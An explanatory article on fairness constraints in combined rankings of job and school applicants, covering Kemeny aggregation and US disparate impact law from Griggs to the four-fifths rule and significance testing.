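# Fairness constraints on combined rankings of applicants and the law of disparate impact in hiring and admissions

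## What does it mean to combine rankings of applicants, and where does discrimination law enter?

Rank aggregation combines several rankings of the same candidates into one. Employers and schools do this whenever they use more than one evaluator to select candidates, as when each member of a hiring committee ranks the finalists, or a fire department adds an oral exam to a written one. The evaluators may be people, tests or statistical models, and each produces an input ranking. The combined list is the consensus ranking, and its first k places, the top-k, usually determine who gets an interview, an offer or a seat.

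Chakraborty, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Rank Aggregation under Fairness Constraint*, trace the mathematics of combining rankings to Borda and Condorcet, who wrote in the 1780s, and to a 1959 article by John Kemeny, whose method underlies most of the work on fair hiring lists. American discrimination law in this area dates mainly from the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Around 2020, computer scientists began to write fairness constraints for consensus rankings, which are conditions on how many members of each group appear and how high they rank. Many of them looked to the law for a target. For example, Cachel, Rundensteiner and Harrison (2022), in *MANI-Rank*, mention the "80%" rule of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces the employment part of the 1964 Act.

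### One application, from screening to offer

Suppose a city has 10 posts to fill and 400 applicants. A screening model scores the applications and passes the 100 with the highest scores. Those applicants take a written test, and the top 30 go on to three interviewers, who each rank all 30. The personnel office merges the interviewers' rankings into one, then merges that with the ranking by test score. It offers the posts to the top 10 people on the final list, moving to the next person whenever someone declines.

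An applicant's final position can depend on the rule for merging the rankings. If the three interviewers place her 2nd, 3rd and 25th and the office averages the places, her average is 10, and she is a borderline case. If the office instead follows the majority of interviewers in each comparison between two candidates, she lands near the top, because two of the three preferred her to almost everyone.

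The model's cut at 100 limits every later merger of rankings, although it is not a merger itself. Cachel and Rundensteiner (2024) point out that methods for fair aggregation assume every evaluator has ranked every candidate. That is false in this kind of pipeline, because the interviewers never saw 370 of the applicants. A constraint on the final list can rebalance only the 30 people still on it.

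Many employers merge scores instead of ranks. In 2003 the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, tested candidates for promotion to lieutenant and captain. According to the legal reference site FindLaw, the written test counted for 60 per cent of the total and an oral examination for 40. A weighted sum also produces a single ranking, but it takes account of how far apart two candidates scored, which rank aggregation in the strict sense ignores. The distinction hardly matters to a person who ends up too low on the list, and New Haven's list led to the leading legal case on the conflict central to this subject.

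### Distances between rankings

We need a measure of disagreement between rankings to judge how well a combined ranking represents its inputs. The usual measure is the Kendall tau distance, which is the number of pairs of candidates that appear in opposite order in two rankings. For n candidates, it ranges from 0, when the rankings are identical, to n(n − 1)/2, when one is the reverse of the other.

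The Spearman footrule instead adds up the number of places by which each candidate's position differs between the two rankings. If σ(u) is the place of candidate u in one ranking and η(u) the place in the other, the footrule is the sum of |σ(u) − η(u)| over all candidates. *Rank Aggregation with Proportionate Fairness* (Wei, Islam and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Diaconis and Graham that the footrule is at least the Kendall tau distance and at most twice that distance.

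Both compare one ranking with another. The Kemeny distance compares one ranking with a set of input rankings by summing its Kendall tau distances to each of them. A Kemeny consensus is a ranking that minimizes this sum.

For example, three evaluators might rank three candidates A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C. Three candidates can be ordered in only six ways, so one can try them all.

| Possible consensus | Distance to A-B-C | Distance to A-C-B | Distance to B-A-C | Kemeny distance |
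|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A-C-B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| B-A-C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| B-C-A | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| C-A-B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| C-B-A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

A-B-C has the smallest total distance, 2, compared with 3 for each of the other two input rankings. It agrees with the majority on every pair, since two of the three evaluators put A above B, all three put A above C, and two put B above C. The footrule picks the same list here, with a total of 4 against 6 for each of the others. Majority preferences can also form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In that case, the Kemeny consensus is still the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual pairwise judgments.

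Wei and colleagues give a larger example, in which a university committee of four ranks 12 applicants for faculty posts. The first two members disagree on 12 of the 66 pairs, and the footrule between their rankings is 22. The consensus has a Kemeny distance of 34, so it overrules 34 of the committee's 264 pairwise judgments, about 13 per cent. By that standard it summarizes the committee's views well. It places three women first, then six men, then three women. If the university has three posts and the first three applicants accept, every post goes to a woman. If candidates decline and the university makes offers down to ninth place, six men and three women receive offers. The balance between groups depends on how far down the list the offers go, and the Kemeny distance does not measure that balance.

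### How a bias passes through the merger

Combining several opinions sometimes dilutes the prejudice of any one evaluator. If one interviewer marks women down and another marks men down, the two errors can offset each other. *FairFuse* (2022), which presents a visual tool for building consensus rankings, claims that unfair inputs will produce an unfair consensus. That is too strong as a general rule, but it holds when the inputs are biased in the same direction.

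Cachel and colleagues tried this on simulated examination scores for 200 students, ranked separately in mathematics, reading and writing. For each group they took all the pairs made up of one member and one outsider, and computed the share in which the member ranked higher. A share of one half is even treatment. Students with subsidised lunches scored 0.28, 0.37 and 0.32 on the three tests, and the other students 0.72, 0.63 and 0.68, so the gaps were 0.44, 0.26 and 0.36. In the Kemeny consensus the gap was 0.34. That is almost exactly the average of the three. (Family income is not a characteristic that the statutes below protect, but the gap between the highest and lowest of the five racial groups behaved in the same way, at 0.37, 0.27 and 0.24 in the inputs and 0.30 in the consensus.)

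Cachel and colleagues also warn that biased rankings "may escalate" when combined. Their examination data show a bias carried over, not one that grew. Growth is possible all the same, and four candidates are enough to produce it. Let A and B be men and C and D women, and let three evaluators rank them as follows:

- A-C-B-D
- A-D-B-C
- B-C-A-D

Each evaluator prefers the man in three of the four comparisons between a man and a woman, and each ranks one man and one woman in the top two. The exception is C above B for the first evaluator, D above B for the second and C above A for the third, and the other two evaluators disagree with each exception. The consensus ranking is A-B-C-D, which follows the majority on every pair and so has the smallest Kemeny distance. It prefers the man in all four comparisons, so an employer with two posts to fill hires two men, which none of the evaluators would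 have done alone.

Majority voting can also amplify individual bias. Suppose a man and a woman are equally able, and each evaluator, judging independently, has a 60 per cent chance of preferring the man. A majority of three evaluators will prefer him about 65 per cent of the time, and a majority of nine about 73 per cent. The same arithmetic makes a committee more accurate than its individual members when each is more likely than not to be right. Rankings show whether evaluators agree but not why, so no aggregation rule can use rankings alone to distinguish a shared prejudice from a shared and correct perception of ability. Discarding biased rankings is a poor remedy because, as Cachel and colleagues note, even a biased ranking contains useful information about the order of candidates within each group.

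### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognizes two kinds of discrimination, and both can apply to a ranked list. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, forbids an employer to refuse to hire someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". It also forbids classifying applicants on those grounds in ways that would tend to deprive them of opportunities, so it covers the early stages of hiring as well as the final offer.

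Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. In *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977), the government alleged that a trucking company had hired Black and Spanish-surnamed workers as servicemen or local drivers and kept them out of better-paid long-distance driving jobs. The Supreme Court agreed that the government had proved this. Disparate treatment does not require hostility. Under Title VII, the characteristic need only be one motivating factor among others, and an employer cannot defend intentional discrimination on the grounds of business necessity.

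Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a practice that is neutral on its face. The founding case is *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high school diploma and passing scores on general tests. The Court held these requirements unlawful. As *The Roots of Disparate Impact* summarises the decision, they disqualified Black applicants at a substantially higher rate than white applicants and had no significant relation to success in the job. A disparity is only the first step of such a claim. The employer may respond that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity, so the result could have been different if the tests had predicted performance. Under the U.S. Code, victims of intentional discrimination can recover certain damages that are unavailable when a practice is unlawful only because of its impact.

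Computer scientists use the same two terms more loosely. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, matches disparate impact to outcomes and disparate treatment to process, and points out that a model can reach equal outcomes by favouring a group on one feature and penalising it on another. But Ferrara counts any dependence of the model on group membership as unequal treatment, including dependence through correlated features. A court would normally treat an unintended correlation of that kind as disparate impact. A gap in outcomes that a fairness metric would flag may also be lawful if the employer can justify the practice behind it.

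### Which US law governs whom

Which of the two ideas a rejected applicant can use depends on who did the rejecting.

| Law | Whom it binds | Characteristics | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employers with 15 or more employees, employment agencies, unions | Race, colour, religion, sex, national origin | Disparate treatment and disparate impact |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Private employers with 20 or more employees, public employers, employment agencies, unions | Age, for people of 40 and over | Disparate treatment; disparate impact for employees, with courts divided over job applicants |
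| Title VI of the Civil Rights Act | Schools and other programmes that take federal money | Race, colour, national origin | In private lawsuits, intentional discrimination only |
| Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution | State and local public bodies, including public employers, schools and universities | No fixed list; courts review racial classifications most strictly | Intentional discrimination only |

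A state university is subject to Title VII when it hires a professor, to Title VI when it admits a student, and to the Equal Protection Clause in both cases. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976), a case about a written test for police recruits, that unequal effects alone do not make a public body's practice unconstitutional.

The law is less settled on what counts as evidence of intent. *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (Balingit, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Court took up a challenge to the admissions policy of four selective schools in Maryland. The policy is neutral on its face, but the parents who sued say it was meant to admit fewer Asian American children. Lower courts dismissed the suit because those children were not underrepresented compared with the applicant pool. The Court will consider whether a group must show disproportionate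 harm to prove that a neutral policy targeted it.

### The conflict between the two doctrines

A constraint that reduces disparate impact may itself treat people according to their group. To get one woman into the top two of the four candidates above, the employer only has to swap B and C. This overrules one more judgment and raises the Kemeny distance from 5 to 6, which is a very small change in terms of rank aggregation. In legal terms, though, B has lost a job that the combined ranking entitled him to, and if the algorithm made the swap by reading a column that records each candidate's sex, he lost it because he is a man.

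New Haven faced this problem when it tested firefighters for promotion to lieutenant and captain. On the captain's exam, 16 of 25 white candidates passed, as did 3 of 8 Black and 3 of 8 Hispanic candidates, according to the law firm Littler (2009). The city's rules allowed promotion only from the top three names, and no Black candidate ranked high enough for any open post at either rank. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw out the results. White firefighters who would have been eligible for promotion then sued for disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them under Title VII because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have been liable for disparate impact if it had used the results. The Court did not decide whether the city had also violated the Equal Protection Clause.

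New Haven had not changed any candidate's rank. A fairness constraint that reorders named people by group goes further, and two provisions of Title VII bear on it directly. One forbids employers to adjust employment test scores on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The other states that the law does not require preferential treatment to correct a numerical imbalance. An employer with a skewed list may therefore face liability whether it uses the list as it stands or adjusts it to remove the skew.

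The Justice Department has accused another federal agency, the EEOC, of breaking civil rights law by issuing guidelines that in effect pushed employers to consider race in hiring and promotion, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws with guidelines that pressured employers* (2026).

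## How is a disparate-impact claim proved and answered?

New Haven threw out its test results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. The outcome would have depended on what the losing candidates had to prove and what the city could offer in its defence. The Supreme Court and Congress settled most of the rules on both points between 1971 and 1991, and Congress overruled the Court during that period.

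### From *Griggs* to the Civil Rights Act of 1991

Before the Civil Rights Act, the Duke Power Company employed Black workers only in its labor department, where the best-paid worker earned less than the worst-paid worker in any other department, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* In 1955 the company began requiring a high school diploma for the better departments, and it later added general intelligence tests.

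In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court let stand a finding that the company did not intend its diploma and test requirements to discriminate. The company had even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who went back to finish high school, but it still lost. Nobody there had studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted good work. A vice president testified that the requirements would generally improve the quality of the workforce, yet employees who had neither finished school nor taken the tests were doing well in the departments concerned. The Court traced the racial gap in who met the requirements to the inferior education Black applicants had received in segregated schools. It held that an employer who uses a requirement with such an effect must show a "manifest relationship" between the requirement and the job.

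The opinion did not make clear how close the relationship must be. Rutherglen (2012), in *Major Issues in the Federal Law of Employment Discrimination*, a guide for federal judges, points out that the opinion gives two standards in consecutive sentences, "business necessity" and a relation to job performance. The second is much easier to show. A typing test, for example, is related to a secretary's work even if the office could manage without the test.

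*Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) added a stage. If the employer justifies a test, the plaintiff can still win by showing that another selection method would serve the employer's interest without a similar racial effect.

These cases concerned tests and fixed requirements, but the U.S. Supreme Court extended the doctrine to human judgment in *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988). Clara Watson, a Black bank teller, applied for four supervisory posts, and each went to a white candidate. The bank had about 80 employees and no formal criteria for promotion, and it relied on the opinions of supervisors, who were all white. The Court held that plaintiffs can challenge a subjective practice for its effects. It reasoned that otherwise Duke Power could have kept its diploma rule and its tests and escaped liability by adding a brief interview. A list that merges test scores with interviewers'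 rankings also combines objective and subjective criteria.

The justices in *Watson* disagreed about the burdens of proof. Four of the eight who took part would have required the plaintiff to identify the specific practice behind a disparity, and the employer only to offer evidence of a business reason. They feared that a heavier burden on employers would lead them to adopt secret quotas. Three others would have made the employer prove that the practice was necessary.

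A year later the four gained a fifth vote, in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Two companies ran salmon canneries in Alaska, where Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines and white workers held most of the better-paid jobs elsewhere in the plants. The plaintiffs relied on this contrast. The Supreme Court called it the wrong comparison, because it did not show who was qualified for the better jobs or had applied for them. The Court also required the plaintiffs to show which of the hiring practices they challenged, including nepotism, separate hiring channels and the lack of objective criteria, had caused the gap. If they succeeded, the companies would only have to produce evidence of a business justification, and the plaintiffs would have to persuade the court that it was inadequate.

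Congress responded to *Wards Cove* with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which put the burden of justification back on the employer. But as Rutherglen notes, Congress kept, in nearly identical terms, the decision's requirement that plaintiffs identify a particular employment practice.

### The three steps and their burdens

The 1991 rules are in section 2000e-2(k) of Title 42 of the U.S. Code.

| Step | Who must prove it | What that party must show | Position under *Wards Cove* |
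|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Plaintiff | A particular employment practice causes a disparate impact | The same |
| Justification | Employer | The practice is job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity | The employer produced evidence, and the plaintiff had to persuade the court |
| Alternative | Plaintiff | Another practice would serve the employer's purpose with less impact, and the employer refuses to adopt it | The alternative had to be equally effective |

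The burden of persuasion decides close cases. If the evidence on whether a screening model predicts good work is evenly balanced, the employer loses under the 1991 Act but would have won under *Wards Cove*.

At the first step, the plaintiff usually relies on statistics. The agencies' four-fifths rule is a common starting point, though courts also ask whether chance could explain the gap. The employer can end the case here, without having to justify the practice the plaintiff named, by proving that the practice did not cause the disparity.

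An employer that reaches the second step and offers no justification will probably lose, as a staff lawyer at the EEOC (2000) warned in a letter to a member of the public. How strong the justification must be is less clear, because Congress used both phrases from *Griggs* without choosing between them. Rutherglen notes that a practice need only be "consistent with" business necessity, which is weaker than "required by" it. He also notes that the Supreme Court had been lenient in some of the older cases that Congress meant to restore. In *Washington v. Davis*, the Court accepted a verbal test for police recruits because the scores correlated with scores on another written test at the end of a 17-week training course, although nobody had shown that either test predicted performance as a police officer. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), by contrast, it rejected minimum heights and weights for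 prison guards. The employer said these were a proxy for strength but had no evidence of the connection.

These differences reflect a disagreement about the purpose of the doctrine. On a narrow view, it exists to catch intentional discrimination that plaintiffs cannot prove directly, so a plausible business reason should usually suffice. On a broad view, it exists to remove barriers that hold back women and minorities whatever the employer's motives, so the employer should need much stronger reasons. Rutherglen finds support for both in the case law. The choice matters greatly for a statistical model whose designers had no discriminatory motive, because defending it under the broad view would require much more evidence of its value. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel proposed to narrow the doctrine on constitutional grounds, as Morenoff (2026) describes, but its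 opinion cannot amend the statute.

For the third step, the Act adopts the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided. Rutherglen doubts that this changed much, because *Albemarle* already required the plaintiff to prove an alternative.

### The different defence for age

Congress did not extend the 1991 rules on disparate impact to the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), older police officers challenged a pay plan that gave proportionately larger raises to officers with less than five years' service. The Supreme Court held that the age statute allows disparate-impact claims but rejected this one. The statute lets an employer rely on a "reasonable factor other than age", and the city's aim of matching pay in comparable police forces was reasonable. The officers also failed to identify a specific practice that caused the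 disparity, as *Wards Cove* still requires in age cases.

In an age claim, the employer must prove that the factor it used was reasonable, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2008, but it does not have to show business necessity. It can also win even if a less harmful method was available. *Disparate Impact*, from the law textbook Open Casebook, calls the age claim a "weak version" of the one under Title VII. A merged list with the same statistical effect on older applicants as on women could therefore be lawful under the age rules but unlawful under Title VII.

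### How an employer validates a selection procedure

Under Title VII, the standard way to justify a test is to validate it by gathering evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which the EEOC issued jointly with three other agencies, recognize criterion, content and construct validation.

Criterion validation compares people's scores with a measure of job performance, such as output, error rate or a supervisor's rating. A factory could give its assembly workers a dexterity test and check whether the high scorers work faster and make fewer mistakes. Under the Guidelines, the correlation should generally be one that would arise by chance no more than one time in 20. A very weak correlation can meet that standard in a large sample. With 1,000 workers, a correlation of about 0.06 is enough, although it would account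 for less than half of one per cent of the variation in performance. The Guidelines therefore call for close review of a procedure that combines a large sample, a low correlation and a large adverse impact. A model trained on thousands of past employees is likely to have this combination.

The measure of performance can itself be biased. If supervisors underrate women, a test that accurately predicts their ratings will reproduce their bias and still look valid. The Guidelines therefore warn employers to examine their performance measures. Cost is another obstacle, and Rutherglen cites an estimate of $100,000 to $400,000 for a criterion study in 1978.

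In content validation, the employer shows that the test is a fair sample of the work. A data-entry test would be enough for a job that consists of data entry, but not for a customer service job that also involves taking calls and handling complaints. An employer cannot use this method to justify a test of general traits such as intelligence, leadership or judgment, or of skills that people learn on the job.

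Construct validation is meant for such traits. The employer must show that the test measures the trait and that the trait matters for performance. Proving the second point usually requires a separate criterion study. As Rutherglen observes, an employer would do better to run the criterion study on the test directly.

Courts do not have to follow the Guidelines, which the federal government now plans to rescind. Title VII gives the EEOC no power to issue substantive rules with the force of law, and judges have often accepted less evidence than the Guidelines require. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court found New Haven's tests sufficiently validated without citing the Guidelines.

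### Why a ranking needs more evidence than a pass mark

An employer can use the same test to screen out weak candidates or to rank all the candidates. Under section 1607.5(G) of the EEOC's Guidelines, evidence that is sufficient to support screening may be insufficient to support ranking. The employer needs evidence that specifically supports ranking if ranking has a greater adverse impact than a suitable pass mark would.

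Ranking applicants by test score can have a much larger disparate impact than using the same test with only a pass mark. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take a test for 20 posts, and 90 of the men and 80 of the women pass. The women's pass rate is 89 per cent of the men's. If the employer then hires the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is only a third of the men's. The employer may have good evidence that people below the pass mark cannot do the job, but no evidence that someone who scores 92 will do it better than someone who scores 88. When an employer justifies a test by its content, the Guidelines allow ranking above the minimum only if higher scores are likely to mean better performance.

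This is a serious problem for rank aggregation, because the Kendall tau distance gives every pair of candidates the same weight, whether their scores differ by one point or by thirty. An employer that ranks 30 candidates by test score and uses that ranking as an input adds 435 pairwise comparisons to the aggregation. A validated pass mark supports only the comparisons between a candidate who passed and one who failed, so if all 30 passed, it supports none of them.

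### Why a balanced result does not excuse an earlier stage

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written test before it would consider them further. Of the 48 Black candidates, 26 (54 per cent) passed, compared with about 80 per cent of the 259 white candidates. The agency had already set the pass mark low, apparently to reduce this gap. Four Black employees who had failed the test sued. About a month before the trial, the agency made its promotions from those who had passed, using what the appeals court described as an affirmative-action programme. It promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23 per cent) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (13.5 per cent).

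The agency argued that this final result, the "bottom line", was a complete defence, but the Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority held that Title VII protects each individual's opportunity to compete, and that an employer does not make up for denying it to one Black employee by promoting another. The agency still had to show that the test was job related. Justice Powell, dissenting, thought this inconsistent because the plaintiffs had used group statistics to prove their case. In his view, the employer should have been free to answer with group statistics for the whole process.

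The majority's rule limits what a fairness constraint on a final list can achieve. Suppose that half of the city's 400 applicants in the earlier example are women, and that the screening model passes 70 men and 30 women. A constraint on the final ranking then gives women five of the ten posts, so men and women have equal selection rates overall. But the model rejected 170 women, and passed women at less than half the rate of men. Any of those 170 can challenge the model, and the city will have to justify it. Under the Guidelines, federal agencies usually take no action over a component when the overall result is balanced, but this policy covers only the agencies' own enforcement and does not prevent a rejected applicant from suing.

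### What is the "particular practice" in a merged list?

*Teal* is easy to apply to a screening model with a cutoff, because the model rejects identifiable people. Suppose instead that an employer combines every candidate's test result, model score and place in a panel's ranking into one ranking, so that no single input excludes anyone. None of the Supreme Court cases above involved an algorithm for merging rankings, so it is uncertain how a court would divide this process into practices.

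A plaintiff would most naturally challenge the inputs to the combined ranking. If women do much worse than men on the test but not on the other two inputs, the plaintiff would challenge the test, and the employer would have to validate it. The plaintiff could estimate the test's effect by rerunning the merger without it and comparing the two lists.

The weights can also produce a disparity. Suppose that, on a common scale, men average 10 points more than women on the test and 4 more on the model's score, while women average 5 more on the panel's score. If the employer weights these at 50, 30 and 20 per cent, men's average total is 5.2 points higher. If it swaps the weights of the test and the panel, the gap falls to 0.7 points, although nobody's score on any input has changed. A plaintiff therefore has a good argument that the choice of weights is a practice in its own right. In its Guidelines,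 the EEOC asks employers who assign weights to report them, along with the validity of the weighted total. It also warns that weights chosen to fit one sample tend to make a procedure look more accurate than it is, unless the sample is large or the employer checks the weights on other data.

A challenge to the final list alone is weaker, because the list is the outcome of the practices and *Wards Cove* holds that an unbalanced outcome is not enough. Under an exception in the 1991 Act, however, the court may treat a whole decision-making process as one practice if the plaintiff proves that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis". (The Texas Labor Code's *Burden of Proof in Disparate Impact Cases* uses the same words for claims under state law.) A memorandum that Congress designated as the 1991 Act's legislative history on disparate impact gives the height and weight requirements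 in *Dothard* as an example of practices that a court may analyse together, because both were supposed to measure strength.

Whether the exception applies to a merged list probably depends on how the list was merged. A weighted total is easy to separate. In the example above, the test adds 5 points to the gap, the model adds 1.2 and the panel subtracts 1. A Kemeny consensus can't be broken down this way. In the four-candidate example in the previous section, each of the three evaluators put one man and one woman in the top two, but the consensus put two men there. No evaluator's ranking shows a disparity at that cutoff, so a plaintiff who had to challenge the rankings one at a time would fail. Rerunning the merger without one evaluator does not help her either, because the other two disagree on at least three of the six pairs, and the top two then depend on how the employer breaks the ties.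 The disparity comes from the combination, so the plaintiff should be able to challenge the merging rule or treat the process as a single practice.

The employer's conduct can also make the inputs hard to separate. If the panel saw the model's scores before ranking the candidates, its ranking already reflects the model, so rerunning the merger without the model will understate the model's influence. An employer may also have kept only the final list, and then one of the Supreme Court's reasons in *Wards Cove* for requiring plaintiffs to identify a particular practice does not hold. The Court reasoned that plaintiffs could obtain records of each component, which the Guidelines tell employers to keep when the overall process has an adverse impact.

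If the court treats the process as one practice, the employer must show that the merged ranking as a whole is job related, and a strong test may then compensate for a panel that adds nothing. If the court examines the panel separately and finds a disparate impact there, the panel needs its own justification. Under the Guidelines, an employer with an unscored procedure of this kind can remove the impact, convert the procedure into a scored one and validate it, or justify it in some other lawful way. In *Watson*, four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court thought employers would often find subjective judgments easier to defend than standardized tests. Three replied that the employer must still prove the link to the job, although it could use expert testimony or past success instead of a formal study.

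A formal study of the merged list may be impractical. The city in the example hires 10 people out of 400, so it will only learn how those 10 perform. All 10 come from near the top of the list, which leaves little variation in rank to compare with their performance. The Guidelines allow an employer to borrow a criterion study from elsewhere if, among other conditions, the people in the study did substantially the same work. The Guidelines do not accept a vendor's promotional literature or customer testimonials as a substitute.

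## How unequal must selection rates be before the law takes notice?

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity a plaintiff must prove at the first step of a disparate-impact claim. Courts rely mainly on significance tests, which often give a different result from the agencies' four-fifths rule. Computer scientists have mostly adopted the four-fifths rule.

### The four-fifths rule and its exceptions

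A group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied. Under section 1607.4(D) of the Uniform Guidelines (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally treat a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. They generally do not treat a rate above four-fifths that way.

Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of a procedure that selects 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white applicants. The ratio is 67/90, or 74 per cent, so the procedure fails the rule's 80 per cent threshold. It would have passed if it had selected 72 per cent of the Black applicants.

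The word "generally" leaves room for exceptions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer's conduct discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruiting drive has made the applicant pool atypical. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at results over a longer period or from the same procedure used elsewhere. They may also infer adverse impact from an employer's missing records if a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the labour market.

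The 80 per cent figure has no deep rationale. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace it to California's 1972 guidelines and found no official explanation for it. According to one account they cite, some drafters wanted 70 per cent and others 90. The drafters also wanted a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not be expected to run one, so a simple ratio came first. The federal agencies adopted the 80 per cent figure in 1978 to focus on serious cases.

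### What courts use instead

Selection rates usually differ somewhat by chance, so courts ask whether chance could plausibly explain the gap in a particular case. Let p₁ and p₂ be the selection rates of two groups with n₁ and n₂ applicants, and let p be the overall rate. If group membership made no difference to selection, the gap p₁ − p₂ would vary around zero with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)). Dividing the actual gap by the standard error gives what lawyers call the number of standard deviations. Chance alone produces a gap of two or more standard deviations about one time in 20. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about the selection of grand jurors, the Supreme Court suggested that chance is a suspect explanation for a gap greater than "two or three standard deviations".

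If an employer selects 50 per cent of 1,000 men and 40 per cent of 1,000 women, the ratio of the two rates is 80 per cent, which meets the four-fifths rule. But the standard error of the difference is 2.2 percentage points, so the 10-point gap is about 4.5 standard errors, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 times. If a small employer selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 60 per cent, which fails the rule, but the gap is only about 0.9 standard errors and could easily arise by chance.

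The standard error is an approximation that works poorly for groups as small as ten. Fisher's exact test counts the possible outcomes instead. There are 125,970 ways to choose 8 people out of 20, and in 81,870 of them, or 65 per cent, one group of ten gets at least two more places than the other. Random selection would therefore often produce a gap this large. The choice of test can decide a case. Watkins and Chen mention a 2016 case against San Francisco in which one side's expert found no significant disparity using Fisher's test, while the other's found one using a chi-squared test, which relies on the same approximation as the standard error.

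The two methods also disagree about some of the selections described in earlier sections:

| Selection | Higher group | Lower group | Ratio | Standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written test in *Connecticut v. Teal* | 206 of 259 | 26 of 48 | 0.68 | 3.8 |
| New Haven captain's exam, white and Black candidates | 16 of 25 | 3 of 8 | 0.59 | 1.3 |
| The city's screening model | 70 of 200 | 30 of 200 | 0.43 | 4.6 |
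| The city's ten posts, if seven go to men | 7 of 200 | 3 of 200 | 0.43 | 1.3 |

The disparity in results on New Haven's captain exam would not have been statistically significant on these numbers alone. The firefighters who sued nevertheless accepted that the results of the city's two exams were enough for the first step of a disparate-impact claim.

Courts have never treated the four-fifths rule as decisive. In *Watson*, the Supreme Court noted that it had served as no more than a rule of thumb. Appeals courts have since held that a procedure can meet the rule and still have a disparate impact, and some have refused to rely on a ratio below 80 per cent when the samples were small. *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014) concerned a drug test that nearly all police officers passed, so the ratio of Black to white pass rates was close to 100 per cent. But Black officers failed several times as often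 as white officers, and the difference was statistically significant over thousands of tests, which the appeals court held was enough to show a disparate impact.

Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because they depend on the size of the sample as well as the size of the gap. If a national employer's screening model passes 50 per cent of 20,000 men and 49 per cent of 20,000 women, the gap is two standard errors, though few people would think it important. Raghavan and Kim point out that a significant result may reflect a large sample as much as discrimination, and that a small sample can hide a discriminatory practice. Some courts therefore also ask whether a gap is large enough to matter in practice, and may use the four-fifths ratio or another measure to decide.

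### Why a short list is hard to judge

The four-fifths rule allows a smaller percentage-point gap between groups when an employer selects fewer applicants. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2 per cent of white and 1.5 per cent of Black applicants with one that hires 90 and 73 per cent. The first fails the rule with a ratio of 75 per cent, although the gap is half a percentage point, while the second passes at 81 per cent with a gap of 17 points. The first employer is not obviously the greater threat to equal opportunity.

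This matters for combined rankings because the top-k is often a small fraction of the pool. If the city with 10 posts and 200 applicants of each sex hires six men and four women, the women's selection rate is 67 per cent of the men's, so the city can meet the four-fifths rule only by hiring five of each. Fisher's exact test allows a much larger gap. A split of eight to two or worse would arise by chance about 10 per cent of the time, so only a split of nine to one or worse is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

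Neither answer is much use for a single list of ten. The Guidelines suggest looking at a longer period, which works better. A seven-to-three split is 1.3 standard errors in one year, but 2.9 if it occurs five years in a row. A constraint that enforces the ratio on every list would remove differences that could easily be due to chance.

### How a rule of thumb became a fairness metric

In 2015 Michael Feldman and colleagues published *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact*, which turned the rule into a formula. A set of decisions has disparate impact, by their definition, if

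P(selected | minority) / P(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8.

The four-fifths rule is attractive because it needs only each person's group and outcome, and it gives a single number with a threshold that appears to come from the law. A programmer can also build it into an algorithm. As Raghavan and Kim describe it, the algorithm is then told to find the most accurate model among those whose ratio of selection rates is at least four-fifths, rather than the most accurate model overall.

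Watkins and Chen call the result "epistemic trespassing", a philosopher's term for experts who pass judgment in a field where they lack competence. They describe how the agencies' rule changed when it was turned into the formula. Evidence that an agency would generally look into became the definition of disparate impact. The rule covered jobs, but the formula covers any decision with a good and a bad outcome. The formula also replaces race, sex and ethnic groups with a single division into two groups, and uses the majority in place of the group with the highest rate.

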